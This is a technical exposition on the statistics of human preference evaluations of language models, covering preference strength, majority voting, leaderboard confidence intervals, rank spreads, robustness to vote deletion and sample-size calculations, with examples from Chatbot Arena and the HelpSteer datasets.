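A win rate can also be the same for a small, steady advantage and a larger but erratic one. Suppose A's perceived advantage over B follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1. A wins 60% of the time. Tripling both numbers leaves the win rate at 60%, because it makes every difference three times as large without changing its sign. But if "much better" means a difference of more than 1, the share of "B much better" verdicts rises from 11% to 28%.

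*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) considers automated judges that mark several criteria as pass or fail. It proves that if the hidden scores follow a joint normal distribution, stretching them around the pass mark by any amount leaves every verdict unchanged. A third grade, such as "partly met", adds a second threshold, and if both thresholds stay fixed, any stretch can be detected from the grades.

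Cole then used marks from one automated judge on seven criteria and two sets of science and mathematics problems, and stretched the fitted scores for one criterion at a time. None of the 14 stretches changed the pass/fail marks, but all of them changed the three-grade marks. With 1,024 responses, a statistical test on the three-grade marks would detect a 1.5-fold stretch at least 96.5% of the time. However, the stretches were artificial, and the test used the exact distributions before and after each stretch, which a real analyst wouldn't have.

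The same logic applies to human comparisons, but people's thresholds are more likely to shift than those of a fixed automated judge. If "much better" becomes more common, the language models' responses may have become more variable, or annotators may have started to use the phrase more freely. Cole also shows that some changes can't be detected on any scale, such as a change that happens entirely within "much better".

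### Five annotators, one winner

Researchers often collect several judgements of the same pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. This can exaggerate the winner's lead. If each of five annotators independently prefers A with probability 0.6, the probability that at least three of them do is

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.68$$

Suppose five annotators compare models A and B on each prompt, each independently has a 60% chance of preferring A, and the study records only the majority's choice. A's expected win rate is then 68%. With three annotators it would be 65%, and with 25 it would be 85%. The preferences are the same in each case, so win rates based on majorities aren't comparable between studies with different numbers of annotators.

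How much majority voting distorts the win rate depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs. If all five annotators prefer A on 60% of pairs and all five prefer B on the rest, the majority figure of 60% is correct. But majority voting can also reverse the result. If A wins by three votes to two on 60% of pairs and loses by five to nothing on the rest, it wins 60% of the majorities but only 36% of the judgements. Counting every judgement avoids this, but the standard errors then need to account for several judgements of the same pair.

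*HelpSteer2-Preference* shows how much disagreement processing can remove. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The researchers kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three judgements differed by more than two points. For training, they removed the pairs that rounded to zero, which were 22% of those left.

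Suppose five annotators answer −2, −2, 1, 1 and 1. The three most similar answers are the 1s, so the recorded preference is a unanimous "slightly better" for the second response. The average of all five, however, is −0.2, which slightly favours the first.

The original judgements had an inter-annotator agreement of 0.489 on a version of Cohen's kappa that gives large disagreements the most weight. Zero is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The figure rose to 0.843 after the first two steps and to 0.878 after the third. Wang and colleagues cite the final figure as a sign of reliable data, but discarding judgements that disagree is bound to raise agreement among the rest. The original 0.489 is a better guide to how far two annotators would agree on a new pair.

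The filtering was meant to help train a reward model, a program that learns to score responses as people would, and it did. Keeping the pairs with large disagreements lowered the model's accuracy on a standard test from 93.7% to 92.7%, and using all the annotators' judgements lowered it to 92.3%. But an analyst who wants a win rate over a population of annotators needs the judgements that the filter removes.

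### Do the strengths contain real information?

There is some evidence that the strength of a stated preference carries information. In the small study of repeated judgements described in the first section, people made the same choice again more often after "much better" than after "slightly better". If they had picked strengths at random, the two rates should have been about equal.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether strengths help a reward model learn which response people prefer. Let Δ be the program's score for the preferred response minus its score for the other, let σ be the logistic function, and let m be the recorded strength from 1 to 3. They compared three penalties for the program to minimise:

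$$-\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The left penalty is the ordinary Bradley–Terry one, which ignores the strength of the preference. The middle one pushes the program to separate the scores by a margin that grows with that strength, and the right one counts a "much better" judgement three times. If the annotators said "much better" and the program correctly scores the preferred response 1 point higher, the penalties are 0.31, 2.13 and 0.94. The margin version therefore penalises a correct prediction quite heavily when the gap between the scores is too small.

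The researchers trained each version twice, once starting from a general language model and once from one already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs in which the better response is known.

| Use of strength | From a general language model | From a helpfulness predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| As a margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
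| As a weight | 92.7% | 93.7% |

RewardBench checks only which response gets the higher score, so these results suggest that the strength of a preference helps to predict even its direction. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the gains from weighting are about one percentage point and the researchers also used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each program to report. When they trained language models directly with the three penalties, an automated judge gave the models almost identical scores on one test (52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with a margin of error of nearly 3 points).

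Giving "slightly better" judgements less weight may also help by reducing the influence of annotators' mistakes, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, are more common when two responses are close. The strength of a preference is then useful as a measure of how reliable its direction is, even if "much better" doesn't mean three times as much as "slightly better".

### The case for ignoring strength

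Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, argues that the size of a difference between ratings is often false precision, and that a win rate is easier to interpret and survives changes in how a judge uses the scale. Sood's data come from automated judges. A small language model rated 480 responses, and its ratings correlated only 0.39 with those of a stronger model. It gave 61% of the responses the same rating, 0.85. But when it rated two responses differently, the stronger model agreed about which was better 73.6% of the time.

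The contrast is smaller than it seems. The 73.6% excludes pairs that the small language model rated equally, and it falls to 64.1% when Sood counts those as half right. If both sets of ratings were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.39, they would agree on the order of 63% of pairs, so the directions are about as reliable as one would expect from the ratings. Agreement was also higher (82.0%, again without ties) when the stronger language model's ratings differed by a large amount, so the size of the difference was not pure noise. Sood accepts that win rates aren't enough for safety thresholds or for weighing costs against benefits.

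Sood's differences come from subtracting two separate ratings, which is cruder than asking someone to compare the responses directly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators also rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that the steps on a human rating scale may not be equal in size, and that averaging ratings can reverse a preference even if the steps are equal. Suppose people round their impressions up to a whole number. Model X's responses are all worth 3.0 and get a 3. Half of model Y's are worth 2.1 and get a 3, and half are worth 3.1 and get a 4. X is better on average, 3.0 to 2.6, but Y has the higher average rating, 3.5 to 3.0.

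People also differ in how readily they use strong words. Suppose seven annotators always answer "A slightly better" and three always answer "B much better". If "slightly" counts as 1 and "much" as 3, with preferences for B scored as negative, the average is −0.2, which favours B even though seven of the ten annotators prefer A. The three may have noticed serious errors in A's responses, or they may call every difference large. Either way, averaging the strengths gives each of them three times as much influence as each of the other seven. An analyst who finds that A wins often but loses badly should therefore check whether the same annotators reported both the slight wins and the heavy losses. If they did, differences in how readily people use strong words can't explain the pattern.

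The use of a scale varied widely in a much larger dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for which more than 6,400 annotators compared 40,476 pairs of responses using the same six strengths. For general, scientific and coding prompts, the averaged preferences have two peaks, near −2 and 2, but for multilingual prompts they have a single peak near 0. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the first three groups, and Translated supplied those for the multilingual one.

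Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar responses. Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, whose judgements have a single peak. The multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, but so did the coding prompts, whose judgements have two peaks. Whatever the cause, a higher average strength in one group may not mean that the language models differed more in quality there.

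### Separate thresholds for each annotator

An ordered logit model can allow for different uses of the scale by giving annotator j a personal threshold:

$$\tau_j = \tau e^{a_j}$$

Annotators with a negative a_j answer "much better" more readily than those with a positive a_j. If δ is 0.4, an annotator with a threshold of 0.5 answers "A much better" 48% of the time, and one with a threshold of 2 does so 17% of the time. Both prefer A in 60% of judgements, and the statistical model gives them the same δ. Annotators therefore no longer gain influence on the scores just by always using strong words.

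This works best when each annotator has made many judgements. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators probably made around 20 to 30 each on average, which is not much for estimating a personal threshold. Treating a_j as a random effect helps, because it pulls uncertain thresholds towards the typical one. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* describes another option, which is to let thresholds depend on known characteristics of the annotators. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an obvious characteristic to use would be the company that recruited them.

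Personal thresholds can't show whether someone who often says "much better" exaggerates or perceives larger differences between responses. They are also symmetric, so they can't represent a language model that wins slightly but loses badly. An analyst who suspects this pattern could let the threshold for a heavy loss differ between language models, or report how often each answer occurred.

### Weighting wins by strength

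A quicker method is to fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and give stronger wins more weight. *HEART* (2026) does this in a comparison of emotional-support messages written by people and by language models. Human and automated judges pick a winner and rate the strength of the win from 1 to 5. The fit multiplies the log-probability of each result by that rating.

When judgements are weighted by strength, a model's rating should no longer be read as a prediction of how often people will prefer it. With two language models, the fitted gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of the total weight of A's wins divided by the total weight of B's. In the example of slight wins and heavy losses, A wins 60% of the judgements with a weight of 1 and loses 40% with a weight of 3, so the gap is ln(0.6/1.2), or −0.69. The usual formula converts this gap to a win rate of 33% for A, which is A's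 share of the total weight rather than the 60% of judgements it won.

Weights of 1 and 3 are the best possible for closely matched language models if the ordered logit model is right and the four answers are equally common. In the derivation above, an answer's contribution to the estimate of δ depends on G_k + G_{k−1} − 1, which in this case is 0.25 for "A slightly better" and 0.75 for "A much better". Compared with an unweighted fit, these weights make the expected gap about 25% larger and its standard error only 12% larger, which recovers all the precision lost by merging the strengths.

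But software can easily get that standard error wrong. If it treats weights as counts, 100 judgements with an average strength of 3 look like 300 judgements. The correct number for closely matched language models is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i m_i\right)^2}{\sum_i m_i^2}$$

where m_i is the strength of judgement i. If strengths from 1 to 5 are equally common, this is 300²/1,100, or about 82. Unequal weights make the result depend more on the strong judgements, so 100 weighted judgements act like fewer than 100 equal ones. A standard error based on 300 would be only about half the correct size.

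*HEART* avoids this mistake because its formula for the standard error of a score, √(1/n), uses the number of comparisons and ignores the weights. But the formula still underestimates the standard error. If the 18 entries on its leaderboard were evenly matched and met equally often, the standard error of one score relative to the average would be about 1.9/√n without weights, and about 2.1/√n with weights spread evenly from 1 to 5. For an entry with 1,000 comparisons, that is 11 or 12 Elo points, whereas the formula gives 5.5.

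Even the larger figure assumes independent judgements, but *HEART* collected five human judgements of each pair from a pool of 15 raters. A sandwich standard error clustered by rater and by conversation would account for both the weights and the repeated judgements, although 15 raters is a small number for clustering.

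## How certain are scores and ranks on a leaderboard?

On a large leaderboard, a typical score is precise to within about 6 to 16 Elo points. Ranks are much less certain, because many language models score within a few points of each other. The usual confidence intervals account only for random variation in the votes. A score can also depend on which pairs the platform chose to compare, and it can be too high if a company tested many versions and published the best.

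### The standard error of a score

A decisive judgement between two language models is most informative when they are evenly matched. If the predicted win rate is p, the judgement adds p(1−p) to the Fisher information about the difference between their scores, which is 0.25 at a win rate of 50% and 0.09 at 90%. Software collects these amounts in the information matrix H:

$$H_{ii} = \sum_{j \ne i} n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij}), \qquad H_{ij} = -\,n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$$

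where n_ij is the number of judgements between i and j. The analyst fixes one score at zero, deletes its row and column, and inverts what remains. The result has the variances of the other scores on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere.

Suppose A, B and C are evenly matched, each pair has 100 judgements, and C's score is fixed at zero. Then

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 50 & -25 \\ -25 & 50 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0267 & 0.0133 \\ 0.0133 & 0.0267 \end{pmatrix}$$

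A's score has a standard error of √0.0267, or 28 Elo points. The difference between A and B has a variance of 0.0267 + 0.0267 − 2 × 0.0133, so its standard error is also 28 points. Ignoring the covariance would give 40 points. Using only the 100 direct judgements would give 35, so the comparisons with C make the estimated difference more precise.

The standard error of a single score depends on the zero point. If the three scores average zero instead, each has a standard error of 16 points, but the standard error of the difference between two scores is still 28. When there are many language models and their scores average zero, the covariances are usually small, so treating the scores as independent is a fair approximation.

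The inverse of H is correct only if the Bradley–Terry model is. The sandwich standard error replaces the predicted variance of each judgement with its actual squared error:

$$V = H^{-1}\left(\sum_t (z_t-p_t)^2\,x_t x_t^{\top}\right)H^{-1}$$

where z_t is the result of judgement t, p_t is the predicted win rate, and x_t is the judgement's row of +1, −1 and zeros in the regression table. The bootstrap instead refits all the scores to each resampled dataset.

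The two methods usually agree closely. When Chiang and colleagues replayed 213,576 Chatbot Arena votes, the sandwich intervals were wider than the bootstrap ones in small samples and slightly narrower in large ones. They chose the sandwich intervals for that reason in their 2024 paper, but Arena's changelog indicates that the leaderboard kept using the bootstrap until July 2025. It then switched to a closed-form interval to save computing time. The software that LMArena released that December runs more than 30 times faster than the old code, partly because of this change. The switch did not make the intervals more accurate, and neither method accounts for people voting more than once.

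### Scores depend on who met whom

If the Bradley–Terry model is only approximately right, the best-fitting scores depend on how many votes each pair has. In the earlier example with win rates of 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 55% for A over C, the scores most closely match the win rates of the pairs with the most votes.

| Votes on A–B | Votes on B–C | Votes on A–C | A's lead over C | Implied win rate |
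|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 70 Elo points | 60% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 123 Elo points | 67% |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 40 Elo points | 56% |

These leads would still differ if there were more votes in the same proportions. How the votes are split among pairs can also change the order. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, equal numbers of votes give all three the same score. If one pair has far more votes than the others, the winner of that pair comes first.

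Chiang and colleagues therefore weight each vote by 1/P, where P is the probability that the site would show that pair. The scores are then the best fit to a schedule in which every pair appears equally often. In the second row of the table, each A–C vote would count ten times as much as the others, and A's lead would return to 70 points. But the standard error of the lead would rise from about 14 points to about 24, because the result would depend mainly on 100 votes. Arena also saw wider intervals and more ties when it introduced an improved weighting scheme in July 2025.

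If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, this loss of precision would bring no benefit. For real votes it seems worth accepting, because without the weighting a language model's score depends on how the site schedules matchups. The weighted scores still depend on which language models are on the list. If one company enters ten similar versions, results against its models count about ten times as much as results against a company with one model.

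### Choosing which pairs to show

A platform can reduce the need for weights by choosing pairs well. Chiang and colleagues proposed showing a pair in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow its interval:

$$P(i,j) \propto \sqrt{\frac{v_{ij}}{n_{ij}}} - \sqrt{\frac{v_{ij}}{n_{ij}+1}}$$

where v_ij is the estimated variance for that pair. With equal variances, a pair with 100 votes would appear about eight times as often as one with 400.

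In a test on simulated votes, estimating the win rates of all pairs to a given precision took 6,800 votes with random choice and 4,400 with the adaptive rule. Estimating the scores took 17,200 and 16,400 votes, respectively. The smaller saving makes sense because the rule targets the win rates of single pairs, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit already combines evidence from all pairs.

Scale AI uses the same formula but can't follow it exactly, because one model in each pair must be the one the user is already talking to. It draws a pool of pairs with the formula, then waits for users who are talking to either model in a pair. This spreads comparisons across language models more evenly than their popularity alone would. However, Scale AI's published equations give every comparison equal weight, so the remaining imbalance can still affect the scores.

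Platforms also have reasons to depart from the most efficient schedule. Under LMArena's 2025 policy, a new language model had five times the normal sampling weight until it reached 3,000 votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that in early 2025 a single OpenAI or Google model could appear in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka. LMArena replied that it shows the best language models more often to improve the experience for visitors.

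### From intervals to ranks

In November 2025, LMArena began to publish two kinds of rank. The raw rank is a language model's position by score. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow:

- The best rank is 1 plus the number of other language models whose lower limit is above this one's upper limit.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of others whose upper limit is above this one's lower limit.

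Here is the rule applied to three language models whose scores each have a standard error of 3 points:

| Language model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1494.1 to 1505.9 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1491 | 1485.1 to 1496.9 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1480 | 1474.1 to 1485.9 | 3 | 2 to 3 |

The site previously published only the best rank, which favoured new language models because their intervals were wide. Scale AI's 2025 leaderboard had the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the seventh-highest score but was ranked fourth, because only three competitors had intervals entirely above its own. The rank spread shows this uncertainty. In the sample output of LMArena's software, Grok 4 has the third-highest score of the ten language models listed, with an interval from 1078 to 1108, and its rank spread is 2 to 8.

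Requiring the 95% intervals of two scores to be separate is stricter than testing the difference between the scores at the 5% level. If the scores of A and B are independent and each has a standard error of 3 points, the standard error of their difference is √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, and a difference of 8.3 points is significant at the 5% level. The intervals separate only when the difference reaches 2 × 1.96 × 3, or 11.8 points. A's lead of 9 points over B is therefore significant even though their intervals overlap. Requiring separate intervals amounts to testing the difference at the 0.6% level.

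Under LMArena's still stricter definition, two language models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. The spreads of A and C share rank 2, so A and C count as tied, even though their intervals are well apart and the 20-point difference is 4.7 standard errors. An interval for the difference, calculated with the covariance, is a better guide than the spreads for someone choosing between two particular language models.

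### Confidence in the whole ranking

A ranking depends on every score, but each 95% interval is for only one. If a leaderboard has 20 language models and the errors in their scores are independent, all 20 intervals contain the true scores only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). With 50 models, this falls to 8%.

The overlap rule is strict enough to make up for some of this, but not all. If 20 language models were equally good, about 38% of the time at least two of their intervals would not overlap, and the leaderboard would show a difference that doesn't exist. The rule is therefore too lenient for the ranking as a whole, although it is too strict for a single comparison chosen in advance.

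One remedy is to widen the intervals until all of them contain their true scores at the same time in 95% of cases. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the permitted 5% error equally among the 20 intervals. Each interval then extends 3.02 standard errors either side of its score, which is 9.1 points instead of 5.9 in the example. If every interval contains its true score, every rank spread also contains the true rank.

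Chiang and colleagues instead used a joint region based on the chi-squared distribution. With 20 language models, the interval for each score extends 5.5 standard errors either side of the estimate, which is even wider than with Bonferroni. They acknowledged that a valid ranking requires a correction of this kind, but published uncorrected intervals alongside the corrected ones because the correction is so conservative. LMArena's 2025 description of the rank spread mentions no correction.

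### How few votes can change the leader?

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. Their program estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models' scores, removes the votes that most help the leader stay ahead, and refits the scores to confirm that the leader changes.

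Removing two of the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview above GPT-4-0125-preview. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker language models, which ranked 43rd and 45th. The last column of the table uses the older interval-based ranks, in which several language models can share first place. A change in that column means that a language model joined or left the group sharing first place.

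| Human votes | Total | Deletions to change the top score | Deletions to change the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

Deleting a small fraction of votes can reverse even a well-supported lead, so these numbers are less alarming than they sound. Suppose A beats B by 5,150 votes to 4,850, which is three standard errors from a tie. Deleting 301 of A's wins, or 3% of the votes, puts B ahead. With a million votes, a lead of three standard errors is 501,500 to 498,500, and deleting 0.3% reverses it. The evidence for A is equally strong in both cases, and the fraction is smaller in the second only because there are more votes.

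Deleting votes at random has much less effect. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, and it never changed in their other datasets. The two-vote result therefore mainly shows that two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied, which their overlapping intervals also showed.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because it used expert annotators and carefully designed prompts. But it also covered only six language models and had far fewer votes, either of which could explain much of the difference. Their method is more useful for finding influential votes to inspect, and it doesn't assume that votes are independent.

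*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to reversing and adding votes. On Chatbot Arena, they could change the leader with five deletions, three reversals or nine additions. Their counts differ from the earlier ones, sometimes greatly. On WebDev Arena, they needed 179 deletions, while Huang and colleagues needed 18. Neither program tries every possible set of votes, so the true minimum could be lower than either figure.

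They also used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked language model had to overtake its neighbour by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average. Between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, for example, the number of deletions rose from 2 to 19. Thirty well-chosen reversals changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of language models on Chatbot Arena, and thirty random ones changed almost nothing.

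Worst cases matter more when someone tries to manipulate the ranking. In simulated attacks across the datasets, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed about 74 votes on average to move a chosen language model across a ranking boundary, compared with 92 for an earlier method.

Removing a language model can have a larger effect than changing a few votes. Deleting the most influential one on Chatbot Arena, along with its 6.2% of the votes, changed the ranks of 28 others, one of them by ten places. Platforms regularly retire language models, so it matters whether they keep the old votes. Arena said in August 2025 that it still uses battles against retired language models to calculate the scores of current ones.

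### The best of many versions

Suppose a company privately tests ten equally good versions of a language model and publishes only the one with the highest score. The highest of ten independent normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so if each score has a standard error of 5 points, the published score will on average be about 7.7 points too high. Its 95% interval will contain the true score only 78% of the time.

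Singh and colleagues found that Meta had 27 private model versions on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The team also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four competitors ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise, but a company that can pick the higher of two scores benefits from that noise.

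The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. Arena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that this result depends entirely on how much the simulated versions vary. Arena simulated identical versions instead and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If 36% of votes are undecided and count as half-wins, the standard error after 3,000 votes is about 5 points, and the best of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 11 points.

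The simulations measure different things. A gain of 50 points from testing 20 versions implies that their scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than the 5 points due to voting noise. About 2 of the 50 points would then be luck, and the rest would reflect voters' real preferences, so the published score would be nearly correct. The competition could still be unfair, because a company that tests 20 versions is more likely to find one that suits Arena's voters than a company that tests one.

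Fresh votes do shrink the error due to luck, as Arena says, but only gradually if the old votes still count. An 11-point error after 3,000 test votes would fall to 6.6 points after 2,000 fresh votes and to 2.8 after 9,000. In its reply, Arena planned that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the site would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The current policy, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, covers any language model the site tested anonymously before release. Under that rule, the score is marked as preliminary until there are "enough fresh votes", but the rule doesn't give a number.

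Calculating the published score from fresh votes alone would remove this error at once, but would widen the interval at first. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since the start of that month.

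## How many judgements are needed to tell two language models apart?

If people prefer one language model's responses 60% of the time, a study needs about 263 independent decisive judgements to have a 90% chance of detecting the preference. It needs about 1,051 if the win rate is 55%, and more than 6,500 if it is 52%. These numbers can be several times larger when the same annotators give more than one judgement. Researchers can save judgements by stopping early or by adding automated verdicts, but the ordinary formulas are wrong in both cases.

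### The power calculation

Power is the probability that a study gets a significant result when there is a real difference to find. Let δ be the distance of the true win rate from 50%, so that δ is 0.05 for a win rate of 55%. Near 50%, the standard error from n independent judgements is 1/(2√n). A result is significant at the 5% level if the observed win rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. The observed win rate also falls short of the true one by more than 1.28 standard errors in 10% of studies. For 90% power, the true win rate must therefore be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors from 50%:

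$$\delta = \frac{3.24}{2\sqrt{n}} \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{3.24^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

Halving δ quadruples n. The last two columns of the table assume that each annotator judges 20 pairs of responses that nobody else sees, and that annotators account for 10% of the variance. The design effect is then 1 + 19 × 0.10 = 2.9.

| True win rate | Independent judgements | With a design effect of 2.9 | Annotators required |
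|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 263 | 762 | 39 |
| 56% | 730 | 2,117 | 106 |
| 55% | 1,051 | 3,048 | 153 |
| 52% | 6,568 | 19,045 | 953 |

At this correlation, seven annotators' judgements are equivalent to at most 70 independent ones, however many they make, so they can't reliably detect a win rate below about 69%. A lead of 10 Elo points, which is common between adjacent models on a leaderboard, is a win rate of 51.4% and takes roughly 13,000 independent judgements to detect.

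The formula slightly overestimates the number of judgements needed when the difference is large, because it uses the variance at 50%. For a win rate of 65% it gives 117 judgements, while *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of automated judges in medicine, calculated 114. Accepting 80% power instead of 90% reduces every number by a quarter.

Small studies also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 200 judgements, the observed win rate must reach about 57% to be significant. If the true rate is 52%, every significant result in the right direction overstates the better model's lead at least threefold.

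### How close are real comparisons?

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) applied the formula to human votes from Chatbot Arena and to human judgements on MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of prompts. For each pair of language models, Lee discarded the ties, drew n of the remaining judgements at random with replacement, and tested whether the win rate differed from 50%. The share of repeated draws that gave a significant result estimates the power of a study with n judgements.

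Of the 34 Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, six (17.6%) had a win rate within ten points of 50%. The median distance from 50% among those six was 7.2 points, which takes about 506 votes to detect. Across all 34 pairs, the median distance was 32 points, which 26 votes are enough to detect.

The 17.6% is based on only six of the 34 pairs, and even if the pairs were independent, its 95% interval would run from 8% to 34%. Close contests do still occur. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, point out that on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the possible ranks of the top language model ran from 1 to 29.

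Lee's method treats the observed win rate as the true one, which makes the closest pairs look easier to tell apart than they are. If two language models were exactly equal, the observed rate after 200 votes would be an average of 2.8 percentage points away from 50%. From a gap of that size, the formula would calculate that about 3,300 votes could separate the models, although no number of votes could.

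The same problem affects Lee's advice to run a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements and put its result into the formula. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 judgements gives a win rate of 56%, which implies a study of 731 judgements. But the Wilson interval for that pilot runs from 42% to 69%, so the number needed could be 75 or many thousands. It is safer to decide beforehand on the smallest win rate that would matter, such as 55%, and plan a study large enough to detect it.

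Lee assumes that judgements are independent. When Lee allowed for correlation within prompts, the standard errors hardly changed, but over 99.9% of the prompts had only one vote on a given pair, so there were almost no repeated votes in which to detect correlation. Lee did not check for correlation within voters. At the opposite extreme, a separate calculation treats all the judgements as one cluster. With a correlation of only 0.001, no number of judgements would then be enough to detect a 55% win rate. The table above, with 20 judgements per annotator, is more realistic for a paid panel.

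Discarding ties is a smaller problem, since ties don't show which language model is ahead. But the formula then counts only decisive judgements, so if 20% of judgements are ties, a study needs 1,314 in total to get 1,051 decisive ones. Lee also tried counting ties as half-wins, which raised the required numbers, in one case from 186 to 300. Lee's formula overstates this increase because half-wins reduce both the margin and the variance, and the formula accounts only for the smaller margin.

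### Can better prompts reduce the number?

Lee argues that curated prompts make differences easier to detect. For pairs of language models that appeared in both datasets, the median variance in win rate between prompts was 0.066 on MT-Bench, which uses curated prompts, and 0.102 on Arena, about 1.5 times as high. Some of this gap is an artefact, because Arena has only one vote per prompt and Lee's calculation therefore counts all the noise in its votes as variance between prompts. MT-Bench has several judgements per prompt, so the calculation separates out 0.015 as noise between judgements. Adding that back to the MT-Bench figure reduces the ratio to about 1.3.

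Lower variance between prompts also doesn't reduce the required sample by itself if each prompt gets one judgement, because the variance of a judgement is then W(1−W), where W is the win rate, whatever share of it comes from the prompts. Curated prompts reduce the required sample only if they move the win rate further from 50%, and the evidence for that is mixed. MT-Bench's median distance from 50% was 28.5 points, slightly less than Arena's, and three of its 15 pairs were within ten points of 50%.

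Another idea is to collect more judgements on the prompts that best separate two language models. Lee proves that if the difference is spread evenly over all types of prompt, no such scheme can do much better than sampling each type in proportion to its frequency. If the difference is concentrated in a few types, it helps to take a small sample of every type first and then sample more from those with the largest gaps.

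In replays of existing data, this two-stage method gave no average improvement on Arena, where Lee could sort prompts only into coarse types such as language. On MT-Bench it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, but both figures are barely above the 5% expected when the models don't differ. The second stage also measures preferences on prompts chosen for their large gaps rather than on the original mix.

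*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* avoids that problem by giving less weight to judgements on prompts that it oversamples. It uses an AI system to predict which response people will prefer on each prompt, then oversamples the prompts likely to add evidence for the current leader. On Arena votes, this method needed fewer judgements than random sampling in only 57% of trials. A method that oversampled prompts with uncertain outcomes beat random sampling in just 12%. Random sampling is hard to improve on unless the analyst already knows where two language models differ.

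### A non-significant result is not a tie

Suppose model A wins 104 of 200 judgements, or 52%. The 95% interval for its true win rate runs from 45% to 59%, so the p-value of 0.62 does not show that the two language models are equally good. With 200 judgements, a test would fail to detect a true win rate of 55% about 70% of the time.

To show that two language models are practically equal, the analyst first has to decide which differences in win rate are too small to matter. If the limits are 45% and 55%, the analyst runs an equivalence test, which consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a win rate of 45% or less and the other to rule out a win rate of 55% or more. The models are declared equivalent only if both tests are significant. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimated win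 rate, lies wholly between the limits.

With 561 wins in 1,100 judgements, the 90% confidence interval is 48.5% to 53.5%. This lies within the limits of 45% and 55%, so A and B pass the equivalence test. If the two models are exactly equal, the test needs about 1,083 judgements for 90% power, nearly the same as the 1,051 needed to detect a 55% win rate. Limits of 48% and 52% would require about 6,800 judgements.

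Two models can count as equivalent even when the difference between them is statistically significant. If A wins 5,200 of 10,000 judgements, the preference for A is significant, but the 90% interval for its win rate, 51.2% to 52.8%, is well inside the equivalence limits. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the limits, and an analyst who sets them after seeing the data can make almost any close result count as equivalent.

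### Stopping when the result turns significant

Checking the p-value as judgements arrive and stopping once it falls below 0.05 makes a false positive more likely, because each check is another chance to get one. If two language models are equally good and the analyst checks ten times at equal intervals, at least one check will be significant about 19% of the time. If the analyst keeps collecting judgements and checking without limit, a significant result is certain eventually.

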